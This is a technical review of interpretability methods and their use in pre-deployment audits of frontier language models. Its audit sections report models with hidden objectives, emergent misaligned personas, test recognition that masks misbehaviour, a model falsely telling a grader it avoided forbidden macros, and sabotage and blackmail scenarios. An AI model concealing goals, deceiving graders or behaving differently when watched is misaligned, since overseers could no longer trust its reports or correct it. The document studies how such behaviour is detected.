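Practical tests on several kinds of task refute the hope that a good dictionary would be a better general-purpose tool for working with a model's activations. Some of the evidence comes from people who had wanted the method to succeed. Nanda was a senior author of the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and his DeepMind team later gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Still, Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that they did not intend a "wholesale critique of the SAE paradigm".

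The tests have little bearing on circuits, since researchers found induction heads and the rotation method for modular addition by reading weights and intervening on activations, without any dictionary. The tests also do not count against the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Linear probes and difference in means both work by finding a direction, so their success supports that idea. Their success does not establish the further claim of superposition, because a probe for one concept could work whether or not superposition occurs.

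Logistic regression also can't replace sparse autoencoders for their intended purpose, which was to identify a network's parts and show how they produce an answer. It can detect harmful intent almost perfectly without doing either. Researchers who still want to reverse-engineer a network need some way to divide it into parts, and there is no alternative method for this in these comparisons.

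## Dictionary features in audits of frontier models

Before a company releases an AI model, it may carry out a *pre-deployment audit*, in which auditors look for behavior the developers didn't intend, such as deceiving users or sabotaging work. Auditors mostly study what the model writes and does, but since 2025 some have also used sparse autoencoders to examine its activations.

Audits should suit dictionary learning better than the probing benchmarks did, because auditors often don't know in advance what is wrong with a model. A fair test of the method's maturity is whether an audit would have reached a different or less secure conclusion without the dictionary.

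### A model with a hidden objective

In March 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes a blind game. Some researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, and others, who didn't know what it was, tried to discover it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the training worked in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5:

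1. The training text included made-up documents about a fictitious Oxford study of *reward models*, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

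To win, an auditor has to discover that the model knows it is exploiting errors in reward models, not just notice that it keeps adding chocolate to recipes.

Dictionary latents helped auditors win, and Google DeepMind counts the extraction of a hidden goal among the method's successes. But according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the successful interpretability tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behavior back to the training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic replaced the human auditors with AI agents in July 2025. These agents could succeed with a dictionary trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the fake documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worried that the dictionary was only a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

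Marks later acknowledged that ordinary semantic search also did well in the original game. An auditor able to search the training data could therefore have reached the same conclusion without a dictionary. In a real audit, the relevant data might be very rare, or the behavior might not come from any particular documents. A dictionary would be more valuable in those cases, but the one trained without the fake documents failed, which suggests that a dictionary might not work there.

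### Persona latents

A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples can start to behave badly in general. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* and first saw it after training GPT-4o to write insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI with bad advice on health, law, cars and other subjects. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

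The team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to find out what had changed inside the model:

1. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after the harmful training and measured how much each latent's activity increased.
2. They selected 1,000 latents with large increases.
3. They steered the original model with each one and kept the 10 that most strongly produced misaligned answers without making the text incoherent.
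4. They read the texts that activated these 10 latents.

The most effective feature seemed to represent a toxic persona. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. This suggests that narrow training may have broad effects because the model takes on a character who would give bad advice and who behaves badly in other situations too. Reasoning models that the team rewarded for bad answers sometimes described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona.

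The latent's activity separated the misaligned models from the others and sometimes indicated misalignment before the team's tests of the model's answers did. Wang and colleagues proposed using such signals as an early warning. This is the clearest case so far in which a dictionary could change an audit's conclusion. But the team already knew which models had received the harmful training and chose the latents by comparing those models with the original, so the warning might not detect other kinds of misalignment.

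Other researchers have also found persona directions without a dictionary. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites earlier work in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction. The paper itself extracts a persona direction before training any misaligned model. It argues that a direction found beforehand is a better candidate for the cause of the misalignment, because one found afterward might only describe it.

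The dictionary was still good for finding changes when nobody had specified what to look for. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) made a similar comparison in several models and sorted the latents with the largest changes by hand. Most were unrelated to alignment and responded to things like conversation structure. But latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active in every model, while those for refusals and empathetic language became less active.

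### Test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A *system card* is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include tests based on mechanistic interpretability. These tests addressed a real uncertainty about the model.

One behavioral test consisted of 100 invented situations that tempted a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation seemed to be a test. The auditors couldn't tell from this whether Sonnet 4.5 was better behaved or only behaved well when it recognized a test.

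The auditors trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared latent activity in an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with activity in the final one. On several tests of misalignment, latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had increased most. For the 100 invented situations, the auditors measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's remarks about tests could not explain the increase. These top-ten lists also included latents for word fragments and for colons in computer data, so someone still had to pick out the relevant ones.

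The auditors then steered the model away from 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were dictionary latents. The other four could be computed without a dictionary because they were differences between the model's activations for two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

Steering away from any of the 14 latents made the model mention tests less often. In some cases the model also began to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the situations. Steering with ten random latents at the same strength produced no misbehavior, so damage to the model is a less likely explanation.

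The system card's evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion of Google DeepMind's interpretability team that the original tests measured Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests rather than its alignment. In a second set of scenarios, about sabotaging research, steering raised the model's rate of misbehavior from zero to only a few percent, while Sonnet 4 had misbehaved more than 40% of the time. In a third set, about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to have improved in ways that don't depend on recognizing tests.

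Google DeepMind reports that the best direction came from a single pair of prompts rather than from a sparse autoencoder, probably because the auditors already knew what concept they wanted. Suspicion of a test was explicit in the model's output, so they could write two prompts that differed in that respect. The latents represented related ideas, such as fantasy or machine-generated text, and each may have captured only part of the concept. The comparison wasn't carefully controlled, however, because the auditors gave all the latents the same strength but did not match that strength for the directions from prompt pairs.

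Without a dictionary, the audit would probably have reached the same main conclusion. Another method, which uses only the model's outputs, pointed the same way. It exaggerates the difference between the logits of a new model and those of an old one:

amplified logits = new + α(new − old)

When the auditors used Sonnet 4 as the old model and increased α, the amplified model mentioned tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 did.

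But the conclusion would have been less secure without the dictionary, which provided evidence that the representations of fake content had grown during training and supplied the random latents for comparison. It also showed that latents for harmful AI personas and for jailbreaks about misaligned AIs had become less active, which suggested real improvement.

Steering probably exaggerates how much these latents matter in normal use. In an earlier version of the model, the auditors used the latents' natural activity to predict which responses would be misaligned, and the predictions were only slightly better than chance.

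### Dictionary latents in the system cards of 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that auditors used dictionary latents, attribution graphs and activation oracles to investigate particular behaviors. Its section on the model's welfare also examines emotion-related latents during episodes in which the model kept giving an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

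The auditors also tried again to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the steering vectors from that audit as differences between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on a matching control. The auditors had therefore adopted the simpler of the two methods from the Sonnet 4.5 audit for suppressing test recognition.

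Dictionary latents were more useful in explaining why Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's output. The correct answer to a calculation was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could be a sign of deception. An attribution graph included a latent for numbers ending in 91 that was active before the model called the tool. The model gave this earlier answer more weight than the tool's. The auditors already suspected this from another method, so the latents strengthened their explanation but didn't change it.

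Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of its methods, the auditors trained another dictionary and used gradients to estimate which latents had influenced the model's behavior. The latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". A list of active latents like these can suggest hypotheses about an incident.

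### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that describes an activation in ordinary sentences, so nobody has to label latents. A *natural language autoencoder* has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

- The *activation verbalizer* receives an activation in place of a token and writes a few short passages about it.
- The *activation reconstructor* receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation.

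If h is the original activation, z is the text and AR(z) is the rebuilt activation, training minimizes the average value of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when its text leads to a smaller error. This method uses a text of up to about 500 tokens in place of a sparse autoencoder's few active latents.

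This training goal doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The two parts could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries written by another Claude model. They then tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The autoencoders they evaluated explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

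Anthropic used the method in its audit of Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian before the prompt's first plausible clue, the word "vodka". The team therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples. The explanations gave the team a specific reason to look, though someone might have guessed the cause from the model's answers alone.

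The audit of Mythos Preview examined a task in which the model had instructions not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The method's explanations described this line as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model had written nothing to that effect.

The method also suggests that models recognize tests more often than their output indicates. According to Anthropic, explanations for Opus 4.6 showed signs of this on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The figure was 16% in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, though its output never mentioned a test. Making prompts more realistic tended to lower such figures, as expected if they measure real suspicion. But in one test about blackmail, the method detected suspicion less often than the model's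 output openly expressed it, partly because the team examined only 50 tokens from each response. The percentages are more useful for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model is suspicious.

Anthropic also tried the method on the hidden-objective game. Without access to the training data, AI agents discovered the objective in 12–15% of attempts when they had the method and in less than 3% when they did not, even with other interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text had latents for individual habits, such as the one about chocolate, but not for the concept of reward-model bias that connects them.

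This is a clear advantage over dictionaries, although the agents still failed in most attempts. The team also trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier research had found the relevant concept. At a later layer, the explanations mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When agents could search the text from the model's first stage of training, they did well with the search alone, and adding the natural language autoencoder didn't improve their results.

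The biggest weakness is that the explanations contain invented details. One explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that claims about a text's general topic were correct about 64% of the time, but claims about specific quotes or numbers only 24%. Auditors can check such claims against the text, but they have no equivalent check for claims about what the model was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes that recur across several tokens, which are more likely to be true, and to confirm them by other methods.

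Training a natural language autoencoder also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, it took a day and a half on 16 powerful processors. Because the verbalizer is itself a large language model, nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular sentence. Natural language autoencoders are thus not a way to identify a network's parts, and they don't depend on the assumption that features are directions.

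### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic introduced another tool, the *Jacobian lens*, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each activation, it produces a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later.

A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one vector would change another. Here the first vector is the residual stream at layer ℓ for some token t, and the second is the residual stream at the final layer for the same token or a later one, t′. The researchers average this matrix over many pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts:

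J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To interpret an activation h_ℓ, they multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale the result, and apply the matrix W_U, which the model normally uses to turn its final vector into logits:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The average matters because an activation can make a word more likely for reasons specific to one prompt. Averaging across prompts leaves the words that the activation promotes in general.

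Intervening on these directions can affect the model's reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Claude's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6.

The Jacobian lens avoids several problems with trained dictionaries. It has one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, so researchers don't have to label the directions or choose how many to use, and no random seed affects the result. But a concept that takes several tokens to express has no direction of its own in the basic version, and the results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unintelligible. The paper also keeps much of the theory behind sparse autoencoders, since it still describes activations as sums of a few active directions from a larger set.

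Anthropic applied the lens to Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared while the model was still reading the emails that set up the scenario. When the researchers removed these representations, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. This supports the 2025 audit's conclusion about test recognition and shows that researchers can reach it without a dictionary.

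The lens also produced the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit reward models. The generic dictionary had missed this concept. In another model, trained to cheat on its tasks, the lens produced "secretly" and "fraud" during ordinary coding work, although The Decoder reports that the model's visible behavior looked normal. The researchers knew what they had trained each model to do, which made it easier to recognize the significant words.

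### Who can check the results

Most of this evidence comes from the companies that built the models. Anthropic ran all the tests in the Opus 4.6 system card except those it attributes to outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs were among the outside groups that tested the model's alignment. The card places their work under behavioral evidence, separate from its studies of the model's internals.

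Outsiders can't repeat those internal studies because they don't have the required access to Claude's activations. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, but they studied behavior such as sycophancy and cooperation with misuse (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*).

Outsiders can test the methods on other models. Anthropic released code for natural language autoencoders and trained versions for several open models. *JLence* is an independent reproduction of the Jacobian lens that runs on a laptop, with Qwen and Gemma models of up to 9 billion parameters. Such work can show that a method is sound, but it can't confirm what Anthropic found inside Claude. Some behavioral results are hard to check too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported an experiment in which Opus 4.6 was asked for odd numbers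 but gave even ones because its prompt offered a reward for even numbers. They couldn't reproduce this through the public interface.

Anthropic has tested its auditing process as a whole. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company. A person working with an AI agent identified all three and did not wrongly flag either of two harmless models. This is encouraging, but Anthropic was testing itself, on only five models. It also had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behavior, and auditors need interpretability most when a model does hide it.

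Outside readers have found the new methods promising but unproven. In *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Yalvaçer thought the card's most innovative aspect might be its study of when the model recognizes a test without saying so, together with its open discussion of the limits of oversight. The Decoder suggested that natural language autoencoders could become a basis for monitoring AI if researchers can control their invented details, their cost and their dependence on the choice of layer.

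Google DeepMind's team praised the Sonnet 4.5 audit as a good example of useful research, but warned that in such experiments it is hard to verify that a change in behavior comes from suppressing test recognition rather than from a side effect of the steering. Anthropic's random latents address the worry that any strong disturbance would make the model misbehave. They don't address a possibility Anthropic itself raised, that a direction might combine recognition of tests with something about ethical behavior, so that removing it weakens both. Anthropic thought this unlikely, because neither the latents' labels nor the pairs of prompts mentioned ethics, but could not rule it out.

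## Proposed replacements: neurons, weight components and sparsely trained networks

Natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens help auditors without dividing a network into parts, so neither can replace sparse autoencoders in their original role. Kuhn thought scientists give up a paradigm only for another one, which usually has to meet two conditions. It must seem able to solve a recognized problem that nothing else has solved, and it must promise to preserve most of what researchers could already explain. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed three new answers to what a network's parts are. Some returned to the network's existing neurons, some split its weights into components, and some trained new networks to have simple parts.

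### The car detector and the case against superposition

Nick Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that introduced circuits. On October 15, 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding evidence. His working hypothesis is that most neurons are understandable as they are, and that researchers never needed a second network to untangle them.

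His argument begins with a circuit for detecting cars in the image classifier InceptionV1. One layer has a car neuron that takes its input from neurons for windows, wheels and car bodies, and responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal spreads over several neurons that mostly seem to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues thought this happened because it let the network use fewer neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, so a later layer could detect a car from the pattern across the dog neurons. The example was persuasive because the network already had a clean car neuron and then apparently mixed its signal into others.

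Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination. If nothing recovers the car from the dog neurons, the network isn't storing it there. He thinks the connections reflect ordinary generalization, and elsewhere in the essay he describes more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Such a neuron would look like a dog detector to someone who mostly saw pictures of dogs. He also points out that this was the only such circuit the team showed, and he knows of no other published example.

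He gives a similar account of the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which both have a pointed, V-shaped outline. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces activate the neuron too, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. It also fires for pool tables but not for a Doberman's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. These extra cases matter because a person can find something in common between almost any two objects, but "V shape" also predicts which other objects will activate the neuron. However, the original paper listed cat legs as well, which are less obviously V-shaped. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* notes that Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to make clear that the neuron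 still detects cats and cars.

Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization* as a replacement for superposition. During training, a neuron begins to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the mixture arbitrary. Under superposition, a network groups things because they are unrelated and so rarely interfere with each other, whereas under recursive generalization each new meaning is related to an earlier one, even if the last has little to do with the first.

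To test this, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, a network in whose last layer he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons. He kept the size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that engineers have since adopted for other reasons. He then found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, a better architecture with no more neurons should not have removed it. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The toy model of superposition suggests that small networks should pack unrelated features together. Instead, the small networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the large ones had a neuron for each kind. This is the best evidence in the essay, though it depends heavily on one researcher's judgment of what is easy to interpret.

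### How many neurons have one job

Language models matter more for the future of the method. In models such as Llama and Qwen, an MLP neuron takes the residual-stream vector x and computes

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The neuron then adds a × w to the stream. The vectors g, u and w are weights, so they stay the same for every prompt. The SiLU function acts as a gate, because it is close to zero when g · x is strongly negative. When the gate is open, a can be positive or negative, so the neuron adds or subtracts a multiple of w. Cammarata treats the two signs as separate *poles*, since each can have its own meaning.

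In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, the project he had started at OpenAI estimated that about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL were interpretable.

The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that this jump compares different models and different tests. In 2023 a neuron counted only if a short explanation captured more than half of the variation in its activity, including weak activations. The new figure counts neurons with one main function. For a fairer comparison on the same model, Cammarata looked at 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL with newer tools and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. Sampling error is about four percentage points either way, far smaller than the gap between 1.7%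 and 70%. Better tools and a looser definition must account for nearly all of that gap, but nobody has separated their effects.

Cammarata says the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures depends on the layer, on how closely two ideas must be related to count as one, and above all on how weak an activation the researcher considers. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. When Cammarata considers only strong activations, he puts the share at about 97%, although from small samples. He also found that some apparently unrelated functions were errors by his tools. The *Titanic* neuron often fired when the next word would be "boat", which a tool that used only earlier words could not detect.

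Researchers can ignore weak activations only if the model doesn't use them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study from Goodfire. They deleted the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers on every forward pass, and loss rose by 2.9%, which they call a modest effect. This result supports focusing on strong activations, but for the GPT-4 dictionary, a small change in loss corresponded to a large drop in ability.

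Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations by circuit, meaning the earlier neurons that drive it and the later ones that use its output. They called each group a *mode*. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, which the team tested in three ways:

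- *Detection.* A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy.
- *Simulation.* The team deleted a neuron and put back activations guessed from its description. In the range of strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
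- *Synthesis.* From the description, an agent wrote texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The last test is the most convincing, because a description that only summarized a neuron's top examples would not usually help anyone find inputs that activate the neuron more strongly than those examples do.

### Neurons in circuits

One practical reason to prefer dictionaries for tracing circuits was that circuits made of latents seemed much smaller than circuits made of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the difference arose because earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which is the sum of every neuron's activation a times its output weights w. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves. The nonlinear function applies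 to each neuron separately, so training has some reason to line up meanings with neurons, but not with the coordinates of the sum.

They compared the options on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", the model should continue with "are" and not "is", and the reverse for "The parent". The measure m is the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. For each neuron they calculated

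score = (a on "The parents" − a on "The parent") × ∂m/∂a

Researchers kept the highest-scoring neurons, replaced each of the others with its average value, and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. Using activations instead of outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

A better way to estimate the gradient closed the remaining gap. The usual method averages the gradient over several points between the two sentences and is noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues instead held the nonlinear parts of the network fixed while computing the gradient, much as is done for attribution graphs, and needed only one pass. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them almost eliminated the behavior. Circuits of dictionary latents were no sparser. The final tests ran on the original model, so they involved no reconstruction error.

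A small circuit isn't necessarily readable, so the team also repeated Anthropic's study of how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the answer by steering those neurons. At least one of the best results from dictionary methods can therefore be reproduced without a dictionary.

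A two-part study from Anthropic's fellowship program, published in November 2026, examines what neurons write as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the Jacobian lens to read the vector w. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. These inputs look unrelated, and an automated description based on them omits the name they share, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases.

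In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts *at once* about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, since a neuron could still add one concept in some texts and another elsewhere. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Facts were spread out, so making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons were generally related to the fact.

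### Neurons against trained methods

Neurons have to compete with the simpler methods that beat sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, an AI agent or a simple search picked neurons using their top examples, descriptions and outputs. Without labeled data, these neurons were better at spotting harmful text than searches by keyword or similarity, but classifiers trained on labels usually beat them, as they had beaten sparse autoencoders. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Unlike sparse autoencoders, neurons need no extra training and come with every open model.

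Neurons also helped explain why a model can seem to forget. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models from which other researchers had tried to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. The models' accuracy on the standard multiple-choice test fell toward chance. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probability each model gave to the full text of each answer, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026). Fourteen models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions their original versions had got right.

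In the models that looked best on the standard test, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text than before, and the added noise disrupted the answer. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back, while restoring random ones did almost nothing. The study didn't test whether the models could help anyone carry out an attack, but it did produce a finding about a safety method, which is the kind of result critics had asked for from dictionary research.

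### Objections to the neuron program

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks its definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The John neuron shows why this is hard to settle. It can be described as having one job, promoting a word, if the goal is to understand the network's calculation, but as having two if the goal is to tell whether the model is representing hacking or the Bible.

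Nanda also doubts that neurons can give a complete picture, because a neuron whose main role is known could still mean something else in combination with others. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Tigges and colleagues' results don't resolve this doubt, because they are most reliable where a single neuron fires strongly.

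*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) provides contrary evidence. It applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that filled gaps in the family Olah and colleagues had described from neurons. Cammarata attributes the messy neurons to faults that affected the late layers, so his explanation doesn't obviously cover the gaps in the early ones.

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition could be common in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all write into a stream of 1,600 dimensions. If 70% of them have one main meaning, about 215,000 meaningful neurons share those dimensions. Many surely duplicate one another, but their directions could all be perpendicular only if more than 130 neurons, on average, shared each one. The essay therefore strongly challenges superposition as an explanation of polysemantic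 neurons, but is much weaker evidence against the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

### Splitting the weights into components

*Parameter decomposition* responds to the objection that dictionaries describe activations without explaining how the weights produce them. It splits the weights into components that should add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and each input should require as few of them as possible.

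The two-neuron layer that was polysemantic without superposition shows the idea. "Cat" adds 1 to both neurons, and "car" adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. The weight matrix, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input, splits like this:

[1, 1; 1, −1] = [1, 0; 1, 0] + [0, 1; 0, −1]

The first component produces the matrix's whole output for "cat" and the second produces it for "car", so deleting the second changes nothing when the input is "cat". Splitting the matrix by neuron would also give two pieces that add up to the original, but every input would need both. Because the weights can be split cleanly by input even though the neurons can't, this method could succeed where interpreting individual neurons fails.

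*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, from January 2025, introduced the approach with attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method used gradients to estimate which components the network needed for each input, and it worked on toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. Every component was as large as the entire network, so a thousand components would take a thousand times the memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, later that year, used much smaller components and a more direct test. If the network doesn't need a component for an input, removing a random fraction of that component should leave the output unchanged. This method was more stable, but the networks it was tested on were still small.

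By 2026 researchers had moved on to language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a method called VPD, which breaks each weight matrix into *rank-one subcomponents*. Each is the outer product of two vectors, so it reads one direction and writes another:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, also writes a matrix as a sum of this kind. But VPD allows more subcomponents than the matrix's rank, and they are chosen by their effects on the rest of the network, including its nonlinear parts. Researchers can then add related subcomponents to form a full component, which may span several matrices.

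Adam Shai, an interpretability researcher, has objected that parameter decomposition repeats activation decomposition with weights. The training goals do look alike, since a sparse autoencoder is trained to rebuild an activation from as few latents as possible, and parameter decomposition is trained to reproduce an output with as few components as possible. Both methods assume that the description with the fewest parts is the true one, the same assumption that caused problems for sparse autoencoders. But the network computes with its weights, while an activation might contain patterns that come from the data and that nothing later in the network uses. A component has to change the output to be worth keeping. The objection therefore seems right about the method's main assumption but less convincing about what the method measures.

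### Networks trained with few connections

Anthropic's early attempt to train networks without superposition limited how many neurons could be active, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* limited the connections instead. Its first author, Leo Gao, had led the work on the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4. After each training step, his team set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others.

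The team trained these models on Python code and chose simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They then searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task while everything else stayed at its average value. The circuit for quotation marks works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative one for single marks.
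2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, and the model predicts the matching mark.

The circuit uses two neurons, five channels of the residual stream, and two channels within the attention head. Across the tasks, circuits in the sparsely trained models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. The explanation also covers attention, which the work on neurons omits and attribution graphs hold fixed.

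Gao's team estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of the same ability. That is too much for a commercial model. The team also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They suggested using sparse models as model organisms, and they trained small translators between the activations of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one, with results they described as preliminary.

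*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the idea to single weights, but a 2026 post it cites warns in its title that weight-sparse circuits "may be interpretable yet unfaithful". The search for circuits favors small ones that do the task, so it could find one the full model doesn't rely on. Researchers found the same problem in GPT-2, where two largely separate circuits could each identify the indirect object.

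### The candidates and the faults of dictionaries

| Fault of dictionaries | Neurons | Weight components | Sparse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | None | None if every component stays in | None in the sparse model |
| Researchers choose the level of detail | No, the network's size affects it | Partly, through the penalty on components | Partly, through the number of weights kept |
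| Another random seed gives different parts | Not for a given network | Possible | Yes, since it gives a different network |
| Training rewards merged parts | No extra training | Probably | Possibly |

Neurons do best in this comparison because researchers can find them without training anything. That doesn't guarantee they are the right units. A general neuron might fail to activate when a more specific one does, as in feature absorption, and tests that focus on strong activations would tend to miss this. Larger networks also have more specific neurons, which resembles feature splitting, although here the network determines the splits, not the researcher.

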